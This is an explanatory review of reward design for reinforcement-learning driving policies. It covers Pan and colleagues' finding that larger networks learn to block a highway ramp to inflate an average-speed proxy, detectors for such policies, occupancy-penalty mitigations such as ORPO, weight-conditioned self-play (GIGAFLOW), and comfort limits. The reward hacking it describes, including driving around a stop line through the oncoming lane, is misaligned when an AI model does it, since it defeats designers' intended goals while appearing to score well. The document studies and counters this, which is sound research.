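Pan and colleagues wanted to maximise a reward that favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. They replaced it with proxy rewards, which are flawed versions that a designer might use because they are easier to measure. They trained networks of increasing size with PPO, each on a proxy, and then scored the resulting policies on the intended reward.

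| Flaw in the proxy | Did the intended reward fall as networks grew? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses average speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| Counts speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |

The lane-change proxy probably belongs to a second road in the study, a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one.

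### How a parked car raises the average

A car that joins a busy highway makes the cars behind it brake. If it stops on the ramp instead, the highway traffic keeps its speed. The stopped car's speed falls to zero, but it is only one car among many, so the average can still go up.

This example uses invented numbers. Five cars are on the highway and one controlled car is on the ramp, each with 700 metres to go. New cars replace those that leave the highway, so the average speed stays the same over time, but the commute times cover only the original six cars.

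| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 14 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 19.0 m/s | 20.8 m/s |
| Commute of the highway cars | 35 s | 28 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 50 s | never arrives |
| Average commute | 37.5 s | 73 s after five minutes, and rising |

The two measures give different results because a car's speed cannot fall below zero. A car stopped on the ramp lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits, while its commute time grows without limit.

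Blocking raises the average speed only if enough cars benefit. With four cars on the highway and two stuck on the ramp, the average would be 18 m/s with merging and 16.7 m/s with blocking. At these speeds, blocking gives the higher average only with more than 2.8 highway cars for every stuck one. Pan and colleagues note that the highway cars in their simulation greatly outnumbered those on the ramp. If the reward counts speed only near the merge, this limit disappears, because cars stuck farther back are not included in the average.

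A penalty on acceleration does little to prevent blocking. A stopped car does not accelerate, and the highway cars do not have to brake for it. Apart from the penalty for the initial stop, the comfort term therefore also favours blocking, whether it covers only the controlled cars or all cars.

### Larger networks stop on the ramp

Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, changing the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task. Under the average-speed proxy, smaller networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The behavior changed suddenly at a certain network size, where the proxy reward rose quickly and the intended reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition.

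They do not explain why the shift was so sudden, but the example suggests a reason. Suppose the ramp car creeps into traffic at 10 m/s and forces the others down to 15 m/s. The average is then 14.2 m/s, which is lower than if the car merged properly or stopped. A policy that merges well would have to pass through this worse behaviour to discover blocking. Merging well may therefore be a local optimum, and the designer would like the policy to stay there.

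Finer control had a similar effect. In another test, Pan and colleagues rounded the policy's accelerations to multiples of a fixed step. Making the step smaller left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the intended reward.

A designer who tests the average-speed reward on a small network will see cars merging normally and may conclude that the reward is sound. The audit of published rewards warned about tuning a reward with a single algorithm and limited training time, and testing it only on a small network carries a similar risk.

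### The weaker acceleration penalty

Of the four flaws, setting the acceleration penalty too low is the most like an ordinary mistake in weighting comfort, and it did the least damage. With this flaw, the intended reward did not fall as the networks grew.

The ride may still have become less smooth. The results combine commute time and acceleration in one number, so shorter commutes could have offset harsher driving. Pan and colleagues justify the acceleration term by citing carbon emissions and do not mention comfort.

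They also labelled individual policies as acceptable or problematic by their intended reward. For the merge with wrongly weighted terms, presumably the acceleration proxy, they labelled ten policies, and seven were problematic. This is compatible with the first result because the labels compare policies with each other, and some policies can do much worse than others without the larger networks doing worse than the smaller ones.

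### Trying to detect the blocked ramp

A city that measures only average speed would see an improvement when the ramp closes. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could identify bad policies without access to the intended reward. The detector compared each policy with a trusted one that people had checked and found acceptable. For the average-speed proxy, the trusted policy was a network with only four hidden units.

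Every ten steps, the detector compares the actions the two policies would choose in the situation the suspect policy has reached. It measures the gap with the Hellinger distance, which grows as two probability distributions overlap less. It then scores a run by the average distance or by the difference between the largest and smallest distances. The table shows how often a problematic policy scores higher than an acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50 percent.

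| Proxy in the merge | Problematic policies | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 76% |
| Speed near the merge only | 9 of 16 | 75% | 57% |
| Average speed | 7 of 23 | 55% | 71% |

For the average-speed proxy, the average distance was barely better than guessing. The range did better on that proxy but worse on the other two, and a designer would not know in advance which measure to use. The samples are also small. The 81 percent means that the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. On the same ten policies, its best F-1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, was 0.824, the same as it would have got by flagging all ten.

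Recording the longest time any car stands still would reveal a blocked ramp far more reliably. But the designer would have to think of that fault beforehand, and the detectors are meant to catch faults nobody has anticipated.

### Staying close to a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same merge to give reward hacking a testable definition. The definition relies on a base policy, an existing way of driving good enough to serve as a reference. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the intended reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy scores lower on the intended reward than the base policy.

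Pan and colleagues' base policy for the merge is a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. In the traffic it produces, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. But over 30 runs of their trained policies, they found a negative correlation between the two rewards. This is probably because people hardly ever park on a ramp, so a high average speed in human traffic means that cars are flowing freely. A policy that has learned to block the ramp can produce a high average while the cars behind it are stuck.

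The definition sets a clear threshold, but that threshold depends on the base policy. A policy that blocked the ramp in one run out of fifty and merged better than human drivers in the rest might still beat the base policy overall, and then it would not count as reward hacking.

The definition also leads to a remedy, a penalty for spending time in situations that the base policy rarely enters. Training maximises

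J(π) − λ√χ², with χ² = Σ (μ − μ_base)² / μ_base

J(π) is the policy's average discounted proxy reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The occupancy measure μ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each combination of situation and action, and μ_base is the occupancy measure of the base policy. The sum runs over all combinations.

Suppose the base policy spends 0.1 percent of its time standing on the ramp and the trained policy spends 50 percent. If everything else counts as one combination, χ² is about 249. If the base policy stood there 1 percent of the time, χ² would fall to about 24, while the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of the difference between two policies, would fall from 2.8 to 1.6. χ² therefore penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does.

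Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base policy. They measure the gain in each reward in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation between the two rewards is r.

gain in intended reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 249, the subtracted term is about 9.5. Blocking the ramp would have to raise the proxy by more than 9.5 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The bound applies only if the trained policy avoids every combination that the base policy never produces. In some problems, no policy can raise the bound above zero.

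The simulation is too complex for anyone to calculate χ² directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' driving apart, and estimate χ² from its output. They call the whole method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

### Traffic results

The table shows the intended reward in thousands, and values closer to zero are better. Figures for the trained policies are medians over five runs, and the penalised policies use the best penalty strength for each method.

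| Training | Intended reward |
|---|---|
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.4 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Average speed, penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 |
| Intended reward itself | −0.93 |

Without an occupancy penalty, the policy blocked the ramp and scored about 25 times worse than the base policy. With the penalty, it closed 84 percent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the intended reward. So average speed can be a useful reward if the policy is kept from exploiting it.

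The simpler action penalty, which compares what the two policies would do in the same situation, closed 73 percent of the gap. So most of the benefit in the merge came from staying close to the base policy by either measure. The occupancy penalty had a clearer advantage in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the action penalty did not improve on the base policy.

The strength of the penalty matters more than its form. At half the best strength, the occupancy penalty still gave a median of −1.35, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30, which suggests that at least one policy went back to blocking. At a quarter of the best strength, the median was −54. A penalty that was too strong did less harm than one that was too weak. Five times the best strength gave −1.85, still better than the base policy. A designer who cannot find the best strength because the intended reward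 cannot be measured should start with a strong penalty.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports a flaw in how ORPO had been implemented. In the merge task, the discriminator's training loss stayed near its starting value of 1.4, which is what a network would get by guessing. The penalty is therefore very unlikely to have been an accurate estimate of χ², even though it stopped the blocking.

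They trained the discriminator more thoroughly and also tried a max-min method, which trains the policy against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. A linear version considers only weighted sums of speed, acceleration and headway, the gap to the car in front. In their merge, the intended reward gives commute time and acceleration a weight of 1 each and headway a weight of 0.1. The proxy uses the same weights but replaces commute time with speed.

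| Policy | Average-speed proxy | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1,474 | −1,004 |
| ORPO, original | 1,543 | −666 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | 1,501 | −799 |
| Max-min | 1,547 | −750 |
| Linear max-min | 1,522 | −675 |

All four trained policies beat the base policy, and none did better on the intended reward than the original ORPO. The better discriminator cut the time spent in situations the base policy never entered from 0.038 to 0.018 percent, and the max-min policies avoided them entirely. The new methods' advantage is in the worst case. Under the most damaging reward that fits the assumed correlation, max-min scored −268 and the original ORPO scored −19,600. But that reward can be absurd, so a designer who knows fairly well what the reward should measure may prefer the method that scores better on the intended reward.

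The results offer little evidence about comfort, because the two relevant findings concern the weights in the worst-case reward and don't measure the ride. While the linear version was training, most of the weight was on acceleration, and Liu and colleagues suggest that policies accelerate aggressively to gain speed. For the finished policies, most of the weight was on headway.

### Counting the ramp separately

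Some newer merging rewards account for slow traffic on the ramp, which average highway speed leaves out. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the highway cars' average speed and the merging cars' average speed, and penalises time spent below a minimum speed. With equal weights, merging in the six-car example earns 20 + 14 = 34 points and blocking earns 25. Blocking would earn more only if the weight on the merging cars' speed were less than 36 percent of the weight on the highway cars' speed.

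*Z-Merge* (2025) penalises a car if its actions lengthen the queue on the highway before the merge or in the acceleration lane. It also has a comfort term with a threshold of 2.6 m/s². A car waiting on the ramp already meets that threshold, so the queue penalty has to provide the incentive to merge.

Holding cars on a ramp can be worthwhile, because a short wait there can prevent a longer jam on the highway. Ramp meters do this with traffic lights that release cars gradually. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller for such a light. Its reward adds up speeds before, at and after the merge, and subtracts points for crowding and for the queue as a share of the ramp's capacity. Queue length summed over time is proportional to drivers' total waiting time, so the reward counts their delay. But a full ramp subtracts only 1 point per step,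 while the three speed terms can add up to 3, so the reward includes an extra penalty with a weight of 20 once the queue passes 90 percent of capacity.

### From a traffic simulation to a single car

A car rewarded only for its own progress has no reason to block a ramp. In the example, it would earn 14 points per second by merging and nothing by stopping. Blocking increased the reward because that reward pooled every car's speed, unlike the rewards in the earlier sections.

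A reward that counts only the car's own speed has the opposite weakness, because a car that forces its way in and makes five others brake loses nothing for their delay. A designer could add the other cars' average speed to the reward, multiplied by a weight β. Merging would then score 14 + 20β and stopping to block the ramp would score 25β, so blocking would score higher only if β exceeded 2.8. In this example, merging therefore remains the better choice as long as the car's own speed counts at least as much as the others' average.

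The reward can also include a term for completing the merge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), which trains a single car, gives this term a weight of 0.3 and the general driving reward a weight of 0.7. The penalty for a collision is 320 points. A car that waits on the ramp doesn't receive the merge signal, but it still receives whatever the general reward gives for standing still.

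The abrupt shift with network size is harder to generalize. Pan and colleagues found it for four of the nine proxies they tested across traffic, disease control, insulin dosing and a video game, but none of those tests involved a single car with a progress reward and a comfort term. The simulated human drivers also follow a fixed rule, whereas a real driver stuck behind a parked car would honk, drive around it or call for help.

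The occupancy penalty transfers more directly because it does not depend on pooling speeds. People rarely wait at a green light when the road ahead is clear, so the penalty would discourage a policy from doing so, as some versions of Roach did. For the same reason, it would discourage a car from accelerating and braking more gently than people do.

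## Leaving the weights open: one policy for many driving styles

Most of the designers discussed so far fixed the weight on comfort before training. If the ride turned out too rough, they had to pick another weight and train again. The policy can instead take the weights as an input, alongside the car's speed and the positions of other vehicles.

Suppose the reward is progress minus a weight w times discomfort. For every episode, the simulator draws a new w, uses it to calculate the reward, and gives it to the network as an input. As w increases from near zero, the driving that earns the most reward shifts from harsh acceleration to gentle acceleration. Because the network receives w, it can learn a different way of driving for each value instead of a single compromise. After training, an engineer or a passenger chooses w, and the same network drives accordingly. This technique, called conditioning,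 does not close loopholes in the reward. If standing still earns the most at some values of w, a well-trained policy will stand still whenever someone chooses one of those values.

### The GIGAFLOW reward

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, they trained a policy in GIGAFLOW, a simulator they built to run tens of thousands of small traffic worlds at once. Each simulated road user's reward is the sum of the following terms, where α is a weight that the simulator draws at random for each road user and episode.

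| Term | Points | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 for reaching a waypoint, or the final goal at under 3 m/s | none |
| Collision | −α, minus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | −α for crossing the line | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −α per step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane position | up to 0.08α per second, less when off-centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
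| Lane direction | up to 0.0025α per second, with a penalty for facing the wrong way | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Reversing | −α per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Speed | up to 0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s | fixed |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except at rest | fixed |

The comfort term sets a limit of 3 m/s² on both longitudinal and lateral acceleration, and 5 m/s³ on jerk in either direction. The simulator also varies how close a car must come to its goal, from 2 to 12 metres, and which side of the lane the car prefers.

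The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so the comfort weight can be expressed as a delay. A goal worth 1 point loses 0.05 points if the car reaches it 15 seconds later. Leaving aside the speed term, a car with a comfort weight of 0.05 and one goal ahead should accept a delay of up to 15 seconds to avoid exceeding one limit for one step, or up to 3 seconds if the weight is 0.01.

The speed term is another yes-or-no progress signal, since a car aligned with its lane earns the same at 3 m/s as at 20 m/s. Suppose the goal is 1 kilometre away and the car earns nothing after reaching it. Without the lane terms and penalties, driving at 10 m/s earns 0.93 points, creeping at 3 m/s earns 0.83, and parking earns nothing. The slow car collects the speed reward for longer, which makes up for most of what it loses by arriving later. At a comfort weight of 0.05, two violations lose the car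 as many points as creeping does, so it should creep if that is the only way to avoid them.

The policy controls jerk directly. At each step it chooses a longitudinal jerk of −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ and a lateral jerk of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³. Only −15 m/s³, which is meant for hard braking, exceeds the jerk limit, so a car can reach normal speed without exceeding it. Random exploration also causes fewer jolts than it would if the policy chose a new acceleration at each step.

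The same choice of actions also makes early training harder. A policy that picks among the four longitudinal values at random brakes on average, so it seldom reaches a goal by accident. The speed term rewards the policy for moving even before it reaches a goal. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that this term sped up early training and produced policies better at avoiding gridlock.

The training setup is also designed to limit how much a car loses by waiting. The time penalty does not apply while the car is stationary, and no red light in training lasts longer than 10 seconds. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of a 1-point goal by about 0.03 points, so any car with a red-light weight well above that has reason to stop.

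### Self-play on eight processors

In self-play, the same policy controls every road user. GIGAFLOW ran 38,400 worlds with up to 150 road users each, and gave every road user its own size, goal and reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No car had access to another's weights, so the policy had to handle neighbours with unknown driving styles.

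A full training run covered a trillion steps and 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. The policy was trained without any human driving data. It also trained without the penalty that slow cars incur from replayed traffic in V-Max, because the cars behind it could brake.

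### Good scores for progress and comfort

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training. It got driving scores of 93, 99 and 92 on three sets of CARLA routes, while the best hand-written driver got 90, 92 and 83 in the same setup. These routes come from an older version of the benchmark, so the scores are not comparable with CaRL's 64 on longest6 v2.

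nuPlan is the only one of the three that scores comfort. The next table shows results in reactive traffic.

| Driver | Overall | Progress | Comfort | No at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 92.1 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Diffusion-ES | 92.2 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | 93.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 |

GIGAFLOW led on both progress and comfort, so at this level a policy can improve one without giving up the other. But the comfort weight may have contributed little to this result. Apart from hard braking, the policy's chosen jerk of 4 m/s³ is just under nuPlan's longitudinal limit of 4.13 m/s³, and its lateral acceleration cannot exceed 4 m/s², against a limit of 4.89 m/s². A policy with these controls would pass much of the comfort test even if its reward did not include comfort. Running the same policy on nuPlan with the comfort weight at 0 and then at 0.1 would show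 how much the weight contributes, with no retraining. The paper reports no such comparison and does not list the weights used on the benchmarks.

In Waymax, the policy collided in 0.43 percent of about 44,000 scenes and left the road in another 0.43 percent. Its progress averaged 146 percent of the human driver's, but its total distance was only 107 percent of the human total. This supports the earlier suspicion that V-Max's progress figures were inflated by a few scenes in which the human hardly moved.

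A further test measured how closely simulated traffic matched recorded human traffic. Among the eleven learned methods listed, GIGAFLOW's accelerations were the second closest to those of human drivers, but its speeds were the furthest from theirs. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that drives differently from people may fail to coordinate safely with them.

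To find out which weights mattered, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 200 random sets of weights through the same nuPlan scenes, grouped the paths the cars took, and ranked the weights by how well they predicted the group. Preferred lane position ranked first and comfort fourth. With a low comfort weight, the car took more aggressive turns. But the path is a poor measure of smoothness, because the gentle and abrupt stops described earlier follow the same line and end at the same place. The paper does not report how acceleration or jerk changed with the comfort weight, which a passenger adjusting it would want to know.

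### Does conditioning avoid the tuning?

Jaeger and colleagues criticise summed rewards because their trade-offs need careful tuning and because they create local optima. GIGAFLOW's reward is such a sum, and conditioning only postpones the tuning. For a long self-play test, its designers still had to choose a comfort weight of 0.05, half the maximum, and set the weights for collisions and leaving the road to their maximum of 3. Five values for each of the 12 adjustable parameters would give 244 million combinations.

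Still, tuning after training is much faster, since each attempt takes a few simulated drives instead of a ten-day training run. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights until the policy drives as much like a recorded ideal driver as possible. That would work for comfort if the comparison included acceleration and jerk, and if someone had recorded a ride that passengers liked.

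GIGAFLOW also weakens the argument about local optima. When PPO trained a policy on the Roach reward with a mini-batch of 1,024, the car stood still on many routes. GIGAFLOW used PPO and a summed reward too, but with a batch of 256,000, and its cars drove. Adding reward terms together therefore need not make a car stall. The stalling seems to come from the Roach reward's particular terms and training settings.

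Random weights may even have helped the cars start driving. A car with almost no penalties for crashing or discomfort loses little reward by attempting to drive, and because all the cars share one network, what it learns about steering is available to cars with higher penalties. This would have an effect similar to phasing in a penalty, except that low and high weights occur at the same time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained versions without reward randomisation or without conditioning, but they compared these by their combined errors on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, which does not show whether random weights prevent stalling.

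Conditioning may also require more training data, because the policy has to learn many ways of driving. GIGAFLOW trained for a trillion steps, 2,000 times as many as CaRL's 500 million in nuPlan. It scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic, compared with CaRL's 90.6. But GIGAFLOW never trained on nuPlan's maps, so some of the extra data may have gone into learning to drive in unfamiliar places rather than in many styles. How long a trillion steps takes depends on the simulator. CaRL's 300 million steps in CARLA took a week on eight processors, and at that rate a trillion would take 64 years.

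### An attempt to repeat GIGAFLOW

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they eventually want to use them. The policy that transferred better, a transformer, scored 29, 17 and 23 on three sets of CARLA routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93, 99 and 92.

Less training is one possible reason. The transformer was trained on 57 simulated years of driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. But a second network trained on 630 years completed even less of its routes, so the amount of training cannot be the whole explanation. Both networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had not been trained on CARLA's maps.

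The car got stuck in 17 percent of scenarios, either facing an oncoming vehicle while overtaking or partway through a tight turn that it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the tight turns were too different from those in Tartu.

The choice of weights may also have contributed. The tests used the highest value from training for every reward weight. During training, the weights for collisions, leaving the road, red lights and comfort varied independently, so all four were in the top tenth of their ranges for only about one car in 10,000. The policy therefore had little practice with the combination of weights used in the tests. Testing it with average weights would show whether this mattered.

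High weights did not stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward either. About 16 percent of the red-light violations the researchers inspected were reward hacking. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so the policy drove around it through the oncoming lane.

Their comfort term subtracts up to 0.01 points per step when acceleration exceeds 3 m/s², but it does not penalise jerk. The policy sets acceleration directly and can switch from 2.67 m/s² to −2.67 m/s² within 0.1 seconds. That is a jerk of 53 m/s³, more than twice that of the abrupt stop described earlier, and it incurs no penalty at any comfort weight. Sisask and colleagues report that changing the weights produced the intended variety of driving styles, but a passenger who turned up this comfort weight would get gentler acceleration without protection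 from jolts.

### A comfort bonus and an idling penalty

GIGAFLOW's comfort term only subtracts points. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) adds a constant to its comfort term, which raises the old problem of a parked car earning a comfort bonus. Its policy drives in CARLA from camera images that another program first converts into labelled regions such as road and vehicles. The four adjustable preferences are comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness, and their weights add up to 1 in training. A separate core reward for safe driving and navigation always applies.

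The critic predicts a separate return for each of the five parts of the reward, and training combines these returns using the current preferences. Training also reuses each recorded experience with other preferences, so the policy learns about several styles from a single drive.

The comfort reward per step of 0.1 seconds is

r = 1.2 − 0.1|Δsteering| − 0.05|Δthrottle| − 0.3|Δv| − 0.3|Δa| − 0.03|jerk|

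where Δ is the change since the last step, v is speed and a is longitudinal acceleration. A stationary car changes nothing, so it gets the full 1.2 points. The speed preference gives 1.75 points at the target speed and none at a standstill, and the efficiency and aggressiveness rewards are also zero at rest. The core reward includes the same speed term on a clear road, and subtracts 3.5 points for unnecessary idling.

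The next table, calculated from these formulas, assumes a preference for comfort alone, a clear road with a target speed of 30 km/h, and a car in the middle of its lane. It leaves out the rewards for advancing along the route.

| Driving | Without idling penalty | With idling penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.20 | −2.30 |
| 1 m/s, with exploration noise of 0.5 m/s² | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2 m/s, smoothly | 1.62 | 1.62 |
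| 30 km/h, smoothly | 2.95 | 2.95 |

Without the idling penalty, smooth driving would still earn more than parking, but early in training a slow, jerky car would earn less than a parked one, and the policy could get stuck in a local optimum. An episode ends after 200 steps without progress, and the car loses a further 5 points. By then a parked car would have collected 235 points without the idling penalty, or lost 465 with it. Hitting a wall loses 13.5 points, about as much as standing still for six steps, plus an amount that depends on the force of the impact. So the penalty removes the incentive to park, but it also makes almost any driving preferable to waiting.

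This would be risky at red lights, but Surmann and colleagues left traffic lights out of the task. A car in a queue should also be safe if the program detects that it has to wait.

The printed formula leaves unclear whether a car parked on a clear road receives the idling penalty. The first case, "clear path", gives the speed reward, and a later case gives the idling penalty. The parked car fits both. If the program applied the first matching case, the car would receive a speed reward of zero and no penalty, although the penalty is meant for this situation. The description of the penalty suggests that it applies here, and the published code would show whether it does.

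A reward of 2.75 points for braking when an obstacle is ahead could also undo the penalty. If the reward continues while the car is stopped with its brake on, a car set to favor comfort earns 3.95 points per step behind a parked van, more than it would for driving smoothly at the target speed. The 200-step rule would end the episode, but only after 20 seconds of high reward.

### How the driving changed

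Surmann and colleagues raised the weight on each preference from 0 to 1 in steps, over 480 drives in all. More weight on comfort lowered average jerk and average speed, while more weight on speed made the car faster. More weight on aggressiveness raised acceleration and jerk, and more weight on efficiency lowered acceleration without slowing the car.

| Preference | Result at the turn |
|---|---|
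| Speed only | top speed about 4.1 m/s |
| Comfort only | average speed about 2 m/s, lateral acceleration 0.9 m/s² |
| Aggressiveness only | lateral acceleration up to 4.2 m/s² |

The comfortable ride was therefore also slow. The formula does not penalise steady speed, but pulling away, turning and stopping involve larger changes in velocity at higher speeds. The constant bonus did not add an incentive to drive slowly in training. Each route was about 2.5 kilometres long and an episode lasted at most 140 seconds, so at city speeds the episode ended before the car arrived, and a slow car collected the bonus for as long as a fast one.

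Adjustable driving is of limited use if the car often fails to reach its destination. Averaged over all preferences, the policy completed 57 percent of its routes and had a driving score of 42. Surmann and colleagues do not say how many of the incomplete routes ended in a stall, a crash or a timeout. Low speed alone could account for some of them, since a car averaging 2 m/s would cover 280 metres in 140 seconds and the shortest test route was 300 metres.

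### Switching between two policies

The passenger can also choose between policies trained separately. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* uses a language model to classify a spoken request as "fast", "comfort" or "stop", then activates one of two driving policies. Both obey the stop command. They drive on a simulated road with one lane in each direction and control only the car's speed.

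The fast policy's reward gives up to 3 points per step for speed relative to the limit and has no jerk penalty. The comfort policy's reward gives up to 1.5 points for speed, halves the points for following the car ahead at a typical human distance, and subtracts the squared jerk. Both rewards penalise stopping without a reason, so neither policy should gain by waiting at a green light.

The car can change its speed by up to 3 m/s in each one-second step. The table below shows how many points a car loses while accelerating from rest to a speed limit of 12 m/s, compared with one already travelling at the limit. The figures come from the paper's formulas, assuming an empty road and no discounting.

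| Acceleration | Fast reward | Comfort reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² throughout | 4.5 | 20.3 |
| 2 m/s² throughout | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| 1 m/s² throughout | 16.5 | 10.3 |
| 1 m/s², then 2, then 1 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

The fast reward is highest for the hardest start, while the comfort reward is highest when acceleration builds up to 2 m/s² and then eases off. The comfortable start takes seven seconds instead of four, so the comfort reward encourages smoother driving without making it sluggish. But with one-second steps, the reward cannot capture a jolt that lasts a tenth of a second.

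The paper reports that both policies learned stably, obeyed the traffic rules and switched reliably within a single trip. Separate policies are easier to test than a conditioned one, because there are only two of them and each has a fixed reward. But a passenger who wants a driving style between the two would need a third policy, and its designer would have to choose the weights before training.

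## Comfort as a hard limit on the controls

A comfort term in the reward penalizes harsh driving but still allows it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead let their policy choose only commands that keep acceleration and jerk within set limits at every step, so it cannot exceed those limits for the sake of progress or anything else.

For comparison, other policies were trained without hard comfort limits on the controls. The simulator, PufferDrive, uses scenes from the Waymo data and lets the policy drive all the vehicles in a scene. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering rates for each vehicle. One choice doesn't restrict the next, so a car can go from full braking to full throttle in a single step.

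The policies without hard limits on their controls exceeded the limits of Bae and colleagues' aggressive profile, which marks the extremes of observed human driving, on far more than a quarter of their steps. They exceeded the lateral jerk limit most often. The highest jerk was about 46 times its limit, and the highest acceleration was almost twice its limit.

In test scenes that Rothenhäusler and colleagues built by hand, acceleration and jerk spiked just before sharp turns and collisions. They say last-second escapes inflate the safety scores, but violations occurred on more than a quarter of all steps, and such escapes are unlikely to account for that many. The reward covered outcomes such as collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, so the policy was also free to jump between commands in ordinary driving.

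### Why clipping loses fine steering

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to clip each command, which means replacing any value beyond the limit with the limit itself. This works badly for steering, because the same turn of the wheels has a much stronger effect at high speed. In the simulator's model of a car, lateral acceleration is

a = v² × tan δ / L

where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. At four times the speed, the same wheel angle produces sixteen times the lateral acceleration.

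The following example uses invented settings. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles drives straight ahead, and the lateral jerk limit is 5 m/s³. The policy can choose among 13 steering rates, from −60 to +60 degrees per second in steps of 10.

| | At 5 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Highest steering rate within the limit | 32°/s | 2°/s |
| Different steering rates left after clipping | 9 | 3 |
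| Gap between rates if all 13 fit within the limit | 5.3°/s | 0.33°/s |

At 20 m/s, clipping leaves the policy with three choices: 2 degrees per second to the left, 2 to the right, or no change. The other ten commands duplicate one of the two extremes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this "grid collapse". Their adaptive method avoids it by recalculating the permitted range at every step and spreading all the commands across it.

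The calculation starts from the car's current acceleration. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, a car at steady speed must keep its acceleration between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s² in the next step. The acceleration limits may narrow this range. The method finds the permitted range of lateral acceleration in the same way, then solves the formula above for the steering rates that stay within it.

Steering and acceleration also affect each other. A car close to its lateral limit in a bend may have to accelerate less, because a higher speed would exceed the limit. The method therefore tests 17 steering rates and calculates exactly which accelerations each one allows. It then selects a rectangle in which every combination of steering rate and acceleration is permitted, and divides it into a 7 × 13 grid of commands. The rectangle leaves out some permitted combinations. The middle command repeats the car's last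 action whenever the limits allow, so the policy can easily hold a steady course.

The drawback is that the same command produces different accelerations and steering rates at different moments. The policy therefore receives the edges of the rectangle and its own previous action as extra inputs.

### What the limits cost

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained each policy with PPO for 2 billion steps on 80,000 scenes, using three random seeds, and tested the policies on 10,000 held-out scenes. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds. A vehicle leaves the scene when it collides, drives off the road or reaches its goal, so it can have only one of these outcomes. The last column, the share of vehicles with none of them, is 100 percent minus the three published shares.

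| Controls | Goal reached | Collision | Off-road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% | 0.53% |
| Aggressive limits, clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% | 0.75% |
| Aggressive limits, adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% | 0.75% |
| Normal limits, clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% | 4.15% |
| Normal limits, adaptive | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% | 3.85% |

With the limits in place, violations almost disappeared, and the largest remaining one exceeded a jerk limit by only 0.26 percent. The remaining violations occurred when, for example, the front wheels reached their maximum angle, which can make it impossible to stay within the limits.

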